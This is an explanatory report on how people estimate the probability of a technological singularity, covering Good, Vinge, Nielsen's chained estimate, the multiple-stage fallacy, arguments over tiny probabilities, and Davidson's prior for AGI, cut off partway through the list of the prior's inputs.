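# Forecasting the singularity: how people put a probability on it and square it with ordinary economic expectations

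## What it means to price in a singularity

A technological singularity is a transition after which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, is so fast that ordinary forecasts fail. None has happened. The idea developed between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly among mathematicians and science-fiction writers, and forecasters, economists and investors have since tried to estimate its probability. This is hard because nearly every other long-range expectation assumes continuity. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, puts the growth of US output per head since 1870 at about 1.9 percent a year, a pace that held through two world wars and the Great Depression. People who draw up pension plans and thirty-year mortgages assume similar growth for the next few decades.

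Traders say a market has priced in an event when asset prices already reflect the chance of it happening. A person can try to price in the singularity by giving it a probability, revising that probability as years pass without one, and factoring it into their expectations for growth, interest rates and savings.

### From Good to Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good described an early version of the singularity in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, which he explained in a note meant far faster than any previous development in science. His guess for the date was 1978.

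Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, tightened the argument, and the philosopher David Chalmers built his own analysis on it in *The Singularity* (2010). In the passage Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it, a condition Chalmers's quotation omits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

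*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the word famous, defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, saw four routes to it: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He noted that John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, but apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

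Good described a cause of the singularity and Vinge added a consequence for forecasters, but later writers use the term both more loosely and more strictly. Chalmers separates a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a core sense (Good's explosion) and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He illustrates the strict sense with a calculation from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines take over the design. After the first doubling, they do the next two years' work in one year, then the next in six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers grants, but he thinks that speed and intelligence might still rise to whatever limits physics sets.

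### AGI, transformative AI and faster growth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, would come before a singularity. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of AI: at least as intelligent as an average human, more intelligent than any human, and as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Someone may expect the first level but doubt the third, because a war or a deliberate halt could intervene, or because each improvement might be harder than the last. Chalmers's probability of somewhere over one-half before 2100 was only for human-level AI.

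Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect, which must be a large and lasting impact on living standards or on human survival. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky set the threshold at a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed tests was AI able to do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or over half of world wages. A system with narrow abilities could also qualify if it sped up science enough. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that readers tend to imagine something much smaller. He charted six measures of human welfare and power and found that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or either world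 war did. The threshold is still imprecise, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the objection that nobody has made clear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

Growth is easier to measure. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether it could grow by 30 percent a year, doubling every two or three years, and called this explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, defined the term more precisely. Real world output in some year must exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year, so a crash followed by a quick recovery does not count. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* reproduces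 Matt Clancy's calculation that ten years of growth at 20 percent would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2 percent.

An economy growing at a constant 30 percent a year is not a singularity in the strict sense, because its growth is predictable. It would become one only if rising output made growth itself faster. In the simplest model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output depends on ideas and capital, and once machines can replace workers, investment can multiply labour as well. More output then pays for more machines and research, which raise output again. The model reduces to dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where Y is output. If c is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time, but if c is above 1, the doublings get shorter. For example, if c is 2 and the first doubling takes twenty years, the next takes ten and the one after that five, and output becomes infinite after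 forty years. Erdil and Besiroglu find that c exceeds 1 under fairly mild conditions, even though new ideas get harder to find. Using one published estimate of how quickly they get harder to find, it is enough for a doubling of the capital stock, with ideas held fixed, to raise output by about 60 percent.

They do not fully trust the model's result, because regulation, land, energy, or a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could all hold growth down, and because the calculation applies growth theory far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* spread the idea of the singularity, has been reluctant to turn his predictions into growth figures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

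### Credences and how they change

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. In 2016, Karnofsky's credence that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years was at least 10 percent. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would still put the probability at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1 percent or more.

The credence that someone holds before a piece of evidence comes in is the prior. Bayes' rule gives the credence afterwards. For a claim H and evidence E,

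P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)].

Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs as the singularity approached. Suppose a person's prior for a singularity is 10 percent, and such automation is 90 percent likely if one is coming and 45 percent likely if not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the automation raises the probability of a singularity to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.405), or about 18 percent. The increase is modest because ordinary progress would often produce the same automation. Vinge also named a levelling-off of hardware performance in the early 2000s as a sign against a singularity. According to a Gizmodo article, Good, who was a Bayesian, gave even the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence can move a prior of zero.

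Years without a singularity are also evidence. Suppose someone had turned Vinge's remark into numbers, with 90 percent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030 and 10 percent on later or never. If 2026 ends without the event, 22 of those years are gone, and the probability that it will come by 2030 has fallen from 90 to 58 percent. But the hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet, has risen from 3.5 percent for 2005 to 14.5 percent for 2027.

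Whether such numbers deserve trust depends on the forecaster's calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 80 percent of the time on claims to which she gives 80 percent. People often fall short. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* describes a 1960 experiment in which subjects who were 100 percent certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record on singularities. Good's "more probable than not" allowed for the century to end without the machine, so that one miss is little evidence about his calibration. In place of a track record, Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster (someone selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions), recommends projecting a chain of events forward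 or comparing the event with similar but more routine ones. He warns that any realistic forecast made this way should be highly uncertain.

Many published numbers are also conditional forecasts, which give the outcome if a particular scenario comes true. An unconditional forecast averages over all the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths for the US economy, in which AI raises output in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above what it would otherwise be. They don't assign probabilities to these paths. If a reader assigned 60, 30 and 10 percent, the unconditional forecast would be a gain of about 6.7 percent, with nearly half of it coming from the least likely path. Growth on that path reaches 15 percent a year, but the model cannot produce a singularity because it leaves out much of the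 feedback between research and automation.

### Expecting 2 percent and meaning it

The same averaging explains why it is hard to tell from a growth forecast what someone thinks of the singularity. Suppose a person assigns a 10 percent probability to a singularity, represented here by growth of 30 percent a year, and a 90 percent probability to ordinary growth of 2 percent. Their mean forecast is 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 2 = 4.8 percent, while their median forecast is 2 percent. If they report the median, they can forecast ordinary growth and still take the singularity seriously.

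Raising the probability of explosive growth from 1 percent to 49 percent would leave the median forecast unchanged but raise the mean from 2.3 percent to 15.7 percent. So if a central forecast of 2 percent is a median, we can infer only that the forecaster gives explosive growth less than even odds.

Compounding widens the gap. After ten years the slow economy is 1.22 times its present size and the fast one 13.8 times. The mean of the two, weighted as before, is about 2.5 times, equivalent to steady growth of 9.5 percent a year. A person can therefore consistently hold a mean growth forecast of 4.8 percent for next year and a mean forecast for the economy's size in ten years that implies roughly twice that annual rate.

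Which figure to plan on depends on what an error costs. A forecaster who must publish one number and pays a dollar for each percentage point of error should name the median: her expected loss is $2.80 if she says 2 percent and $5.04 if she says 4.8. An investor offered a contract that pays a dollar for each point of growth should look at the mean. The contract is worth $4.80, although nine times in ten it will pay two dollars. (This assumes that a dollar is worth as much to him in a boom as in ordinary times, which is doubtful if the boom makes him rich.)

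For many larger decisions, neither number is enough. An electricity company whose demand grows with the economy, and which builds now for the mean of 2.5 times today's load, would have twice the capacity it needs in the ordinary world and less than a fifth of what it needs in the explosive one. It would do better to work out what each plan would yield in each scenario and weight the results by their probabilities, which would probably favour a plant of ordinary size on a site with room to expand. Wynne and Derr's chart of living standards to 2050 shows why the scenarios have to be kept separate. One hypothetical line climbs towards the end of scarcity and another ends in human extinction, and an average of the two wouldn't help anyone plan. Wynne and Derr put little weight on either and consider an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth for a decade more reasonable, which would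 make Americans a few thousand dollars a head richer in 2050.

### Three questions for eight attempts

It is fair to ask anyone who offers a probability or a date where the number comes from, what would change it, and whether their other expectations agree with it. Good gave the date 1978 "for what it is worth" and did not explain how he reached it. Vinge did better on what would change his forecast, since he said in advance which signs would count for and against it. Someone who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance but plans as if it were impossible or certain has expectations that are inconsistent with their forecast.

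This report asks these questions of eight attempts to price in a singularity. Nielsen splits Vinge's story into three steps and multiplies their probabilities. Davidson derives a prior for AGI from the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed to build it, using a relative of Laplace's rule, a formula for the chance of a first success after a run of failures. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, expert panels and the AI Futures Project have published dates and then moved them. A survey conducted in 2025 and 2026 asked economists directly about growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use long-term interest rates instead of opinions. They reason that people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. Other researchers have studied how bond yields move when companies release new AI models, and the rise in yields during 2026 has made that question more pressing.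 Share prices and the capital spending of the large technology companies are further evidence of what investors believe. The last attempt is a household's decision about how much to save for retirement when a singularity might come first.

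## How small the probability may be: Nielsen's estimate and the dispute over low numbers

Nielsen published his estimate of the singularity's probability in January 2011. Intelligent people had told him with utter certainty that the idea was nonsense, and others, just as certain, that it should be among humanity's central concerns. Anyone who calls it nonsense is giving it a very low probability, even if they don't state a number, and he wanted to see whether anyone could defend a probability that low.

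He split Vinge's story into three events. In event A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. In B, those computers raise their own intelligence rapidly and repeatedly until it is far beyond ours. In C, the world changes so much as a result that the human era ends, which is the singularity. Then

p(C) = p(A) × p(B | A) × p(C | B),

where p(B | A) is the probability of B if A has happened. The equation is exact as long as C cannot happen without B, nor B without A.

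Nielsen looked for the lowest and highest values that a reasonable person might choose, and did not give his own. For A he allowed 0.1 to 0.9. He would have a hard time taking seriously anyone who said 0.01, because that figure would require an insight into human thought, and how it compares with computing, that nobody yet has. The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that intelligence may depend on quantum effects, but Nielsen believes Penrose would admit to being unsure. He also thought 0.99 too high, because intelligence may depend on some physical effect that is extraordinarily hard to engineer, and because there is at least a few percent chance of a major setback to civilisation within the century. He gave B the same range as A, since self-improvement could run into an unforeseen bottleneck, and gave C a range of 0.2 to 0.9.

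The lowest values multiply to 0.002, or one in 500, and the highest to about 0.73. Nielsen considers both ends extreme. With more moderate ranges (0.2 to 0.8 for A and B, 0.3 to 0.8 for C), the product runs from about 1 to 50 percent. A reader who cannot choose and takes the midpoint of each wider range gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55, or about 14 percent.

Nielsen's conclusion is mainly aimed at people who are sure that the singularity won't happen. To get the probability down to one in 500, they must take the most sceptical reasonable view of all three steps, and one in 500 is still a serious possibility for an event of this size. Anyone who puts the probability lower needs a deep and carefully argued reason why one of the steps will fail. Certainty that the singularity will happen is no better justified, because even 90 percent confidence in each step leaves a 27 percent chance that at least one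 of them fails.

### Adding steps

The first reader to comment on the essay objected that Nielsen had built the answer into his assumptions. If each of three factors must lie between 1/5 and 4/5, their product must lie between 0.8 and about 51 percent. The result also depends heavily on the number of steps. If each step has a probability of 0.9, three steps give 73 percent and ten give 35 percent. At 0.5 per step, three give 12.5 percent and ten give 0.1 percent.

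An anonymous commenter proposed a longer chain of required steps. Someone must invent the software, someone must build fast enough hardware, a person with access to both must combine them, the law must let the machine rewrite itself, and so on. A sceptic could argue for a low probability at nearly every step and end up far below one in 500. Nielsen replied that the commenter's middle steps together implied, absurdly, that if someone could design a working AI, there was a 99 percent chance nobody would put it into operation.

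He was right about the arithmetic. Splitting a step in two doesn't change the overall probability if the person doing it is consistent, because each new factor has to be higher than the old one. Someone who thinks the whole scenario is 10 percent likely needs an average of about 46 percent for each of three steps, 68 percent for each of six and 79 percent for each of ten. But a singularity does not divide naturally into three steps, and a writer who began with six and allowed 0.1 for each would have called one in a million reasonable. Nielsen said he had tried several ways of breaking up event A and could not get its probability much below 0.1 without a strained assumption, though he had not spent much time on it. His floor of one in 500 is therefore no more reliable than his judgement of the three events.

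Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, took the method much further. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require machines working on a large scale for under $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

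| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for machines to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electric power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
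| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low answer. They defend their estimate by saying that they chose steps general enough to cover most paths and made the later probabilities properly conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also face a higher risk of war, because a country about to lose its markets and military standing might attack.

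The running cost lowers their estimate the most. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that it would improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. If the cost condition were certain to hold, their total would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. Their low estimate therefore depends heavily on one technical claim that readers can examine, which is more than most low estimates offer. But their question is narrower than Nielsen's. An AI that could do research brilliantly but cost $1,000 an hour and had no body would fail their test, yet it might still set off the intelligence explosion that Good described.

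### Conditional factors and other routes

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He counted six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him no better than even odds at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 75 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the case to show how such estimates go wrong. The 2 percent may have been a fair guess in advance, but Silver's mistake was to ignore what winning the first four stages would show about Trump's chances in the last two.

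A simple example shows the size of the error. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that machine intelligence is easy, in which case each of Nielsen's three steps has a 90 percent chance of success, and a 70 percent chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 20 percent chance. Before anything has happened, each step is 41 percent likely to succeed, and 0.41 cubed is about 7 percent. But if the first step succeeds, machine intelligence is probably easy, so the second step becomes 66 percent likely. If the second also succeeds, the third becomes 83 percent likely. The correct product is 0.41 × 0.66 × 0.83, or about 22 percent, which is about three times the result of multiplying the unconditional probabilities.

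People who know the rule may still apply it badly. Arbital notes that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted there, concludes that nobody should use the method, since even Silver failed with it. That seems too strong. The equation is true, and someone asked directly for the probability of a singularity can be just as badly wrong, with no stages for others to check for the error.

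A chain also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. One of Nielsen's commenters pointed out that C may not need B. Software minds no smarter than people could still run faster and be copied in moments without any schooling, and that alone might transform the world. Nielsen later explained that by C he meant that humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. That makes B necessary again, but it also means his estimate covers a narrower event.

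Leaving out possible routes to the singularity affects low estimates most. Suppose that, if the chain fails, there is still a 5 percent chance of getting there another way. An estimate of 12.5 percent rises to about 17 percent, but an estimate of 0.2 percent rises to 5.2 percent, which is 26 times as high. TFD explains the opposite error in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who lists ten mutually exclusive routes and gives each a 5 percent chance when the right figure is 2 percent will report a 50 percent chance of an event whose probability is 20 percent.

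### One chance in a million

Some sceptics go far below one in 500. In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published an AI risk calculator whose lowest option for the probability of dangerous superintelligence was 0.01 percent. Readers complained that this minimum was too high, and one put the chance of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that almost nobody can justify that much confidence.

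Alexander asks his readers to imagine gods of probability who pay a dollar whenever someone claims to be 99.9999 percent sure of something and is right, and collect a million dollars whenever that person is wrong. Someone whose claims failed once in a million times would about break even. In the experiments he cites, people who put their chance of error on a true-or-false question at one in a million were wrong about 5 percent of the time, so they would lose about $50,000 per claim on average. He also calculates that a million such predictions, at 25 to a page, would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and the forecaster could make only one mistake in all of them.

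Predictions that a technology will not arrive have a poor record. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Forecasts of what will arrive have also done poorly. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether anyone before 1950 wrote a prediction about the twenty-first century that doesn't now seem mostly quaint. He thinks that the lack of a good counterargument matters less the further ahead one looks. This weakens Nielsen's case, which relies on nobody having found the obstacle, but it favours a wide range of credences over a single tiny credence.

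Alexander accepts one-in-a-million claims when a good model supports them. Anyone can be that sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because the rules are known and the tickets can be counted. There is no such model for AI, and any proposed model could be wrong. If a sceptic's model gives a probability of one in a billion, but she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong and a 10 percent chance of the event if it is, her credence should be about one in a thousand. She also has to consider every route to human-level AI. Alexander mentions the theory that evolution had done the hard part of designing a brain by the time it produced a rat. If there is a 10 percent chance that this is true, and a 10 percent chance that researchers reach rat-level AI this century, human-level AI cannot be much less likely than one in a hundred.

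*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, defends very low probabilities on the grounds that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and with 40 coins it is below one in a trillion, so the essay argues that we shouldn't automatically give an unprecedented event a 1 percent chance. But these figures assume that the coins are fair and independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that every coin has two heads, the probability of all heads never falls below 1 percent, however many coins there are. The essay makes a better argument from history, which is that past scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence. That could justify a low probability, but there have been far too few revolutions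 to support one in a million.

### The naming game

Alexander gives reasons against a tiny probability but does not say how large it should be. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have been too quick to settle on 1 percent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) contends that the growth assumptions behind the singularity lack support. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* explains his position that exponential or faster growth in machine intelligence over a long period is an extraordinary claim, which deserves very low credence without extraordinary evidence.

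In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad addresses a related claim, the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. If so, surviving the present would secure an immense future. Another philosopher, Richard Yetter-Chappell, had written that the hypothesis need not be probable to matter, because even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough. Thorstad objects that Yetter-Chappell offers this number in place of an argument.

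Thorstad points out that anyone can name alarming possibilities. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10^-100. The right response is that the story is implausible and has no evidence behind it, and nobody needs to invent an equally unlikely future full of Christmas cheer to offset it. Such probabilities must also be low on average, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive stories can add up to at most 1. Across a thousand such stories, the average cannot exceed 0.1 percent. Thorstad concludes that the default probability of a strong claim about the far future is trivial, and that anyone who wants a larger one must argue for it.

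How much this weakens the case for a singularity depends on how much is being claimed. The versions of the time of perils that Thorstad attacks are true only if extinction risk is perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century, will drop within a few centuries, will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and will then stay low for a million years or more. The claim that machines will, within a century, speed up technology beyond anyone's ability to forecast it could come true in many different ways, and engineers are already working on the first step. The strict version, in which intelligence goes to infinity, is much closer to the carols.

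Yetter-Chappell answered in a comment that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He said he had used 1 percent to explain how expected value works, not to persuade people who think the true figure is negligible. He added that Thorstad had moved from calling the hypothesis "probably false" to doubting that reducing extinction risk matters so much, which does not follow if a small probability is enough. He is right on that last point. Their remaining disagreement is about priors.

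### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tries to explain where such priors could come from. His own first reaction to forecasts of transformative AI was that they were too wild, and he thinks a reaction like this usually rests on a simple argument. For example, a founder who says her startup will be the next Google may have good reasons, but there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none become Google. That low rate serves as a prior, and one can then ask how much evidence it would take to overcome it.

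He gave transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress, more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrived, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaced them could found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the two-thirds by the two 50 percent figures gives about a 17 percent chance that this century is more important than almost any other.

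The simplest objection is that this is one century among many. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, the prior for any one being the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below one in ten million. Karnofsky replies that the centuries are not alike, because for most of its past humanity was tiny in number and hardly advanced. He argues that if humanity ever founds a galactic civilisation, it seems reasonable to guess that it will do so in the next thousand centuries, which brings the prior back to about one in 1,000. Raising that to 15 percent would require the remaining evidence to be about 176 times as likely if this is the most important century as if it isn't. Starting from one in ten million, the evidence would have to be nearly two million times as likely.

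Part of that evidence is that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old. Davidson addresses the second fact in detail with his prior, which he builds from the years of failure so far. Karnofsky finds it reasonable to object that the world does not change as fast as transformative AI would require, and says this makes him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. But growth has mostly accelerated over the long run, so he does not think two centuries of steady growth settle the question. He also doubts that experts have wrongly predicted the near arrival of human-level AI as often as people say. The worst overconfidence ran from 1956 to 1973, and after that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

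Karnofsky distrusts any rule that rejects a claim merely because it sounds wild or lacks expert consensus. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and such a rule would lead them to deny it. This argument is weak on its own, since people who always denied it would be right in 999 centuries out of 1,000. But it does show why the prior cannot settle the question alone, since people in the one exceptional century have to be able to change their minds based on the evidence.

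### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The dispute over small probabilities matters more because expected value multiplies them by the size of what is at stake. Thorstad quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who takes an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 happy people and gives it a 0.01 percent chance of being right. That still leaves 10^48 people in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then save 10^28 lives in expectation, more than any charity could save today. If that reasoning is sound, whoever names the largest number wins the argument, and evidence about ordinary problems hardly counts. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning fanaticism. A contributor to the discussion of *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* describes a rule of thumb against it, which is to suspect a mistake in any argument whose conclusion is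 both speculative and fanatical.

Others would ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but they disagree about where to put it. Thorstad reports that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10^-16. The highest cutoff is 20 billion times the lowest. Thorstad also quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI.

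A singularity to which someone gives 1 percent, or even one in 500, is above all these cutoffs, so its low probability doesn't justify ignoring it. But an argument that depends on several further claims can still fall below them. Three required claims at 1 percent each bring the total to one in a million, and eight bring it to 10^-16, which is below even Monton's cutoff. Thorstad relies on this in a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes", in which each objection removes a few orders of magnitude from the value of protecting the far future. But his strategy also multiplies stages, so each factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones. If the time of perils turned out to be real, some of his other doubts might deserve less weight.

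Most people who try to price in a singularity have far less at stake than 10^52 lives. For a household, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $60,000 is worth six cents, and a 1 percent chance is worth $600. A small probability dominates a decision only if the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks, and there is a limit to how much money can help one family.

### The credences that remain

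A credence much below one in a thousand is hard to defend for a singularity in the broad sense within a hundred years. A sceptic who is 95 percent sure of her reasons, and would give the event only 2 percent if those reasons failed, already gives it about one in a thousand. To go lower, she would need something like the rules of a lottery, which let us calculate the odds. Alexander's argument supports one in a thousand, but not 1 percent. Thorstad is right that anyone who says 1 percent, or 10, needs evidence for it. But the evidence can be ordinary, such as the progress of AI research or the long history of growth, and he does not show that such evidence is too weak to support 1 percent for the broad claim.

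The probability could be higher than Nielsen's upper figure of 73 percent. One commenter put human-level AI this century at 99 percent, barring the collapse of civilisation. With 90 percent for each of the other two steps, that would make the singularity about 80 percent likely. A figure of 99 percent for all three steps together would also require near-certainty about self-improvement and its effects, and nobody has observed either.

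Narrower claims can have lower probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can defend 0.4 percent for cheap, general AI with robots by 2043, because they gave ten reasons, each of which can be challenged. Similarly, a forecast of a galactic civilisation needs more support than a forecast of transformative AI alone.

The remaining range still runs from a fraction of 1 percent to well over half. Some philosophers would accept a range like that as one person's credence. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Nothing suggests a particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so these philosophers would accept an answer such as "10 to 80 percent". A range may honestly describe what a person knows about the singularity,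 but she still has to decide how much to save, and the right amount would often differ between the two ends of the range.

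## Counting the years without success: Davidson's prior for AGI

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and one of its aims from the start was to build a machine with general intelligence. By the end of 2020 nobody had done it. Sceptics cite those 64 years as a reason not to expect such a machine soon, while Karnofsky thought the same record showed that the field was very young. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to work out how much the record should change anyone's expectations.

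Davidson imagined a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and is told once a year how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and whether AGI exists yet. He asked what probability that person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He used the usual definition of AGI, with the added condition that the machine costs no more than a human would. This is close to event A in Nielsen's chain, so the answer would give an estimate for the first of Nielsen's three factors but not the other two.

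### Laplace's rule of succession

The standard formula for such problems comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used the sunrise as his example. Suppose we know only that the sun has risen every day so far. If we estimate the chance of a sunrise tomorrow by the share of past days on which the sun rose, we become certain after a single sunrise. The same method gives a probability of zero for a machine that nobody has built, however short the search has been.

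Laplace avoided both results by treating the probability itself as unknown. Each day, or each year of research, is a trial that succeeds with the same probability p, and before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n failures, each value of p therefore gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under those weights:

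∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With s successes in n trials, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2). It is as if we had watched two extra trials before the real ones began, one a success and one a failure. Davidson calls these virtual observations.

The years from 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 also fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20 percent. By the same calculation, the probability of AGI by 2085, 65 years after 2020, is 50 percent.

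### The trouble with the first year

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, with no trials yet, gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in 1957, the first year of research, and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Nobody familiar with large research projects should have believed that. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that something will happen next year is that it hasn't happened so far, but in 1956 there was already good reason for doubt because ambitious projects usually take a long time. An estimate that starts too high is still too high after 64 failures, though by less.

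Davidson gives an example of the same mistake in the other direction. A new building has been standing for a month, and someone guesses that it will stand for about another month. The guess ignores everything we know about buildings. It would be reasonable only if the building's age were our main evidence about how long it will last.

Davidson also objects that the results depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The rule gives AGI an 83 percent chance in the first decade with two-year trials, 91 percent with one-year trials, and over 99 percent with one-month trials. Trial length affects the early forecasts more than the later ones. After 768 monthly failures by the end of 2020, the monthly version gives a 20.0 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 19.8 percent for the yearly version. The inflated figure for 2036 therefore comes almost entirely from the 50 percent chance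 the rule gives the first trial.

### A rule with four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's trials but lets the user choose the starting point. He replaces the flat spread over p with a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 that includes the flat one and that is easy to update after each failure. The user sets four inputs:

- the first-trial probability f, which is the chance of success on the first trial;
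- the number of virtual successes v, which controls how quickly failures change the estimate;
- the start time, before which failures don't count;
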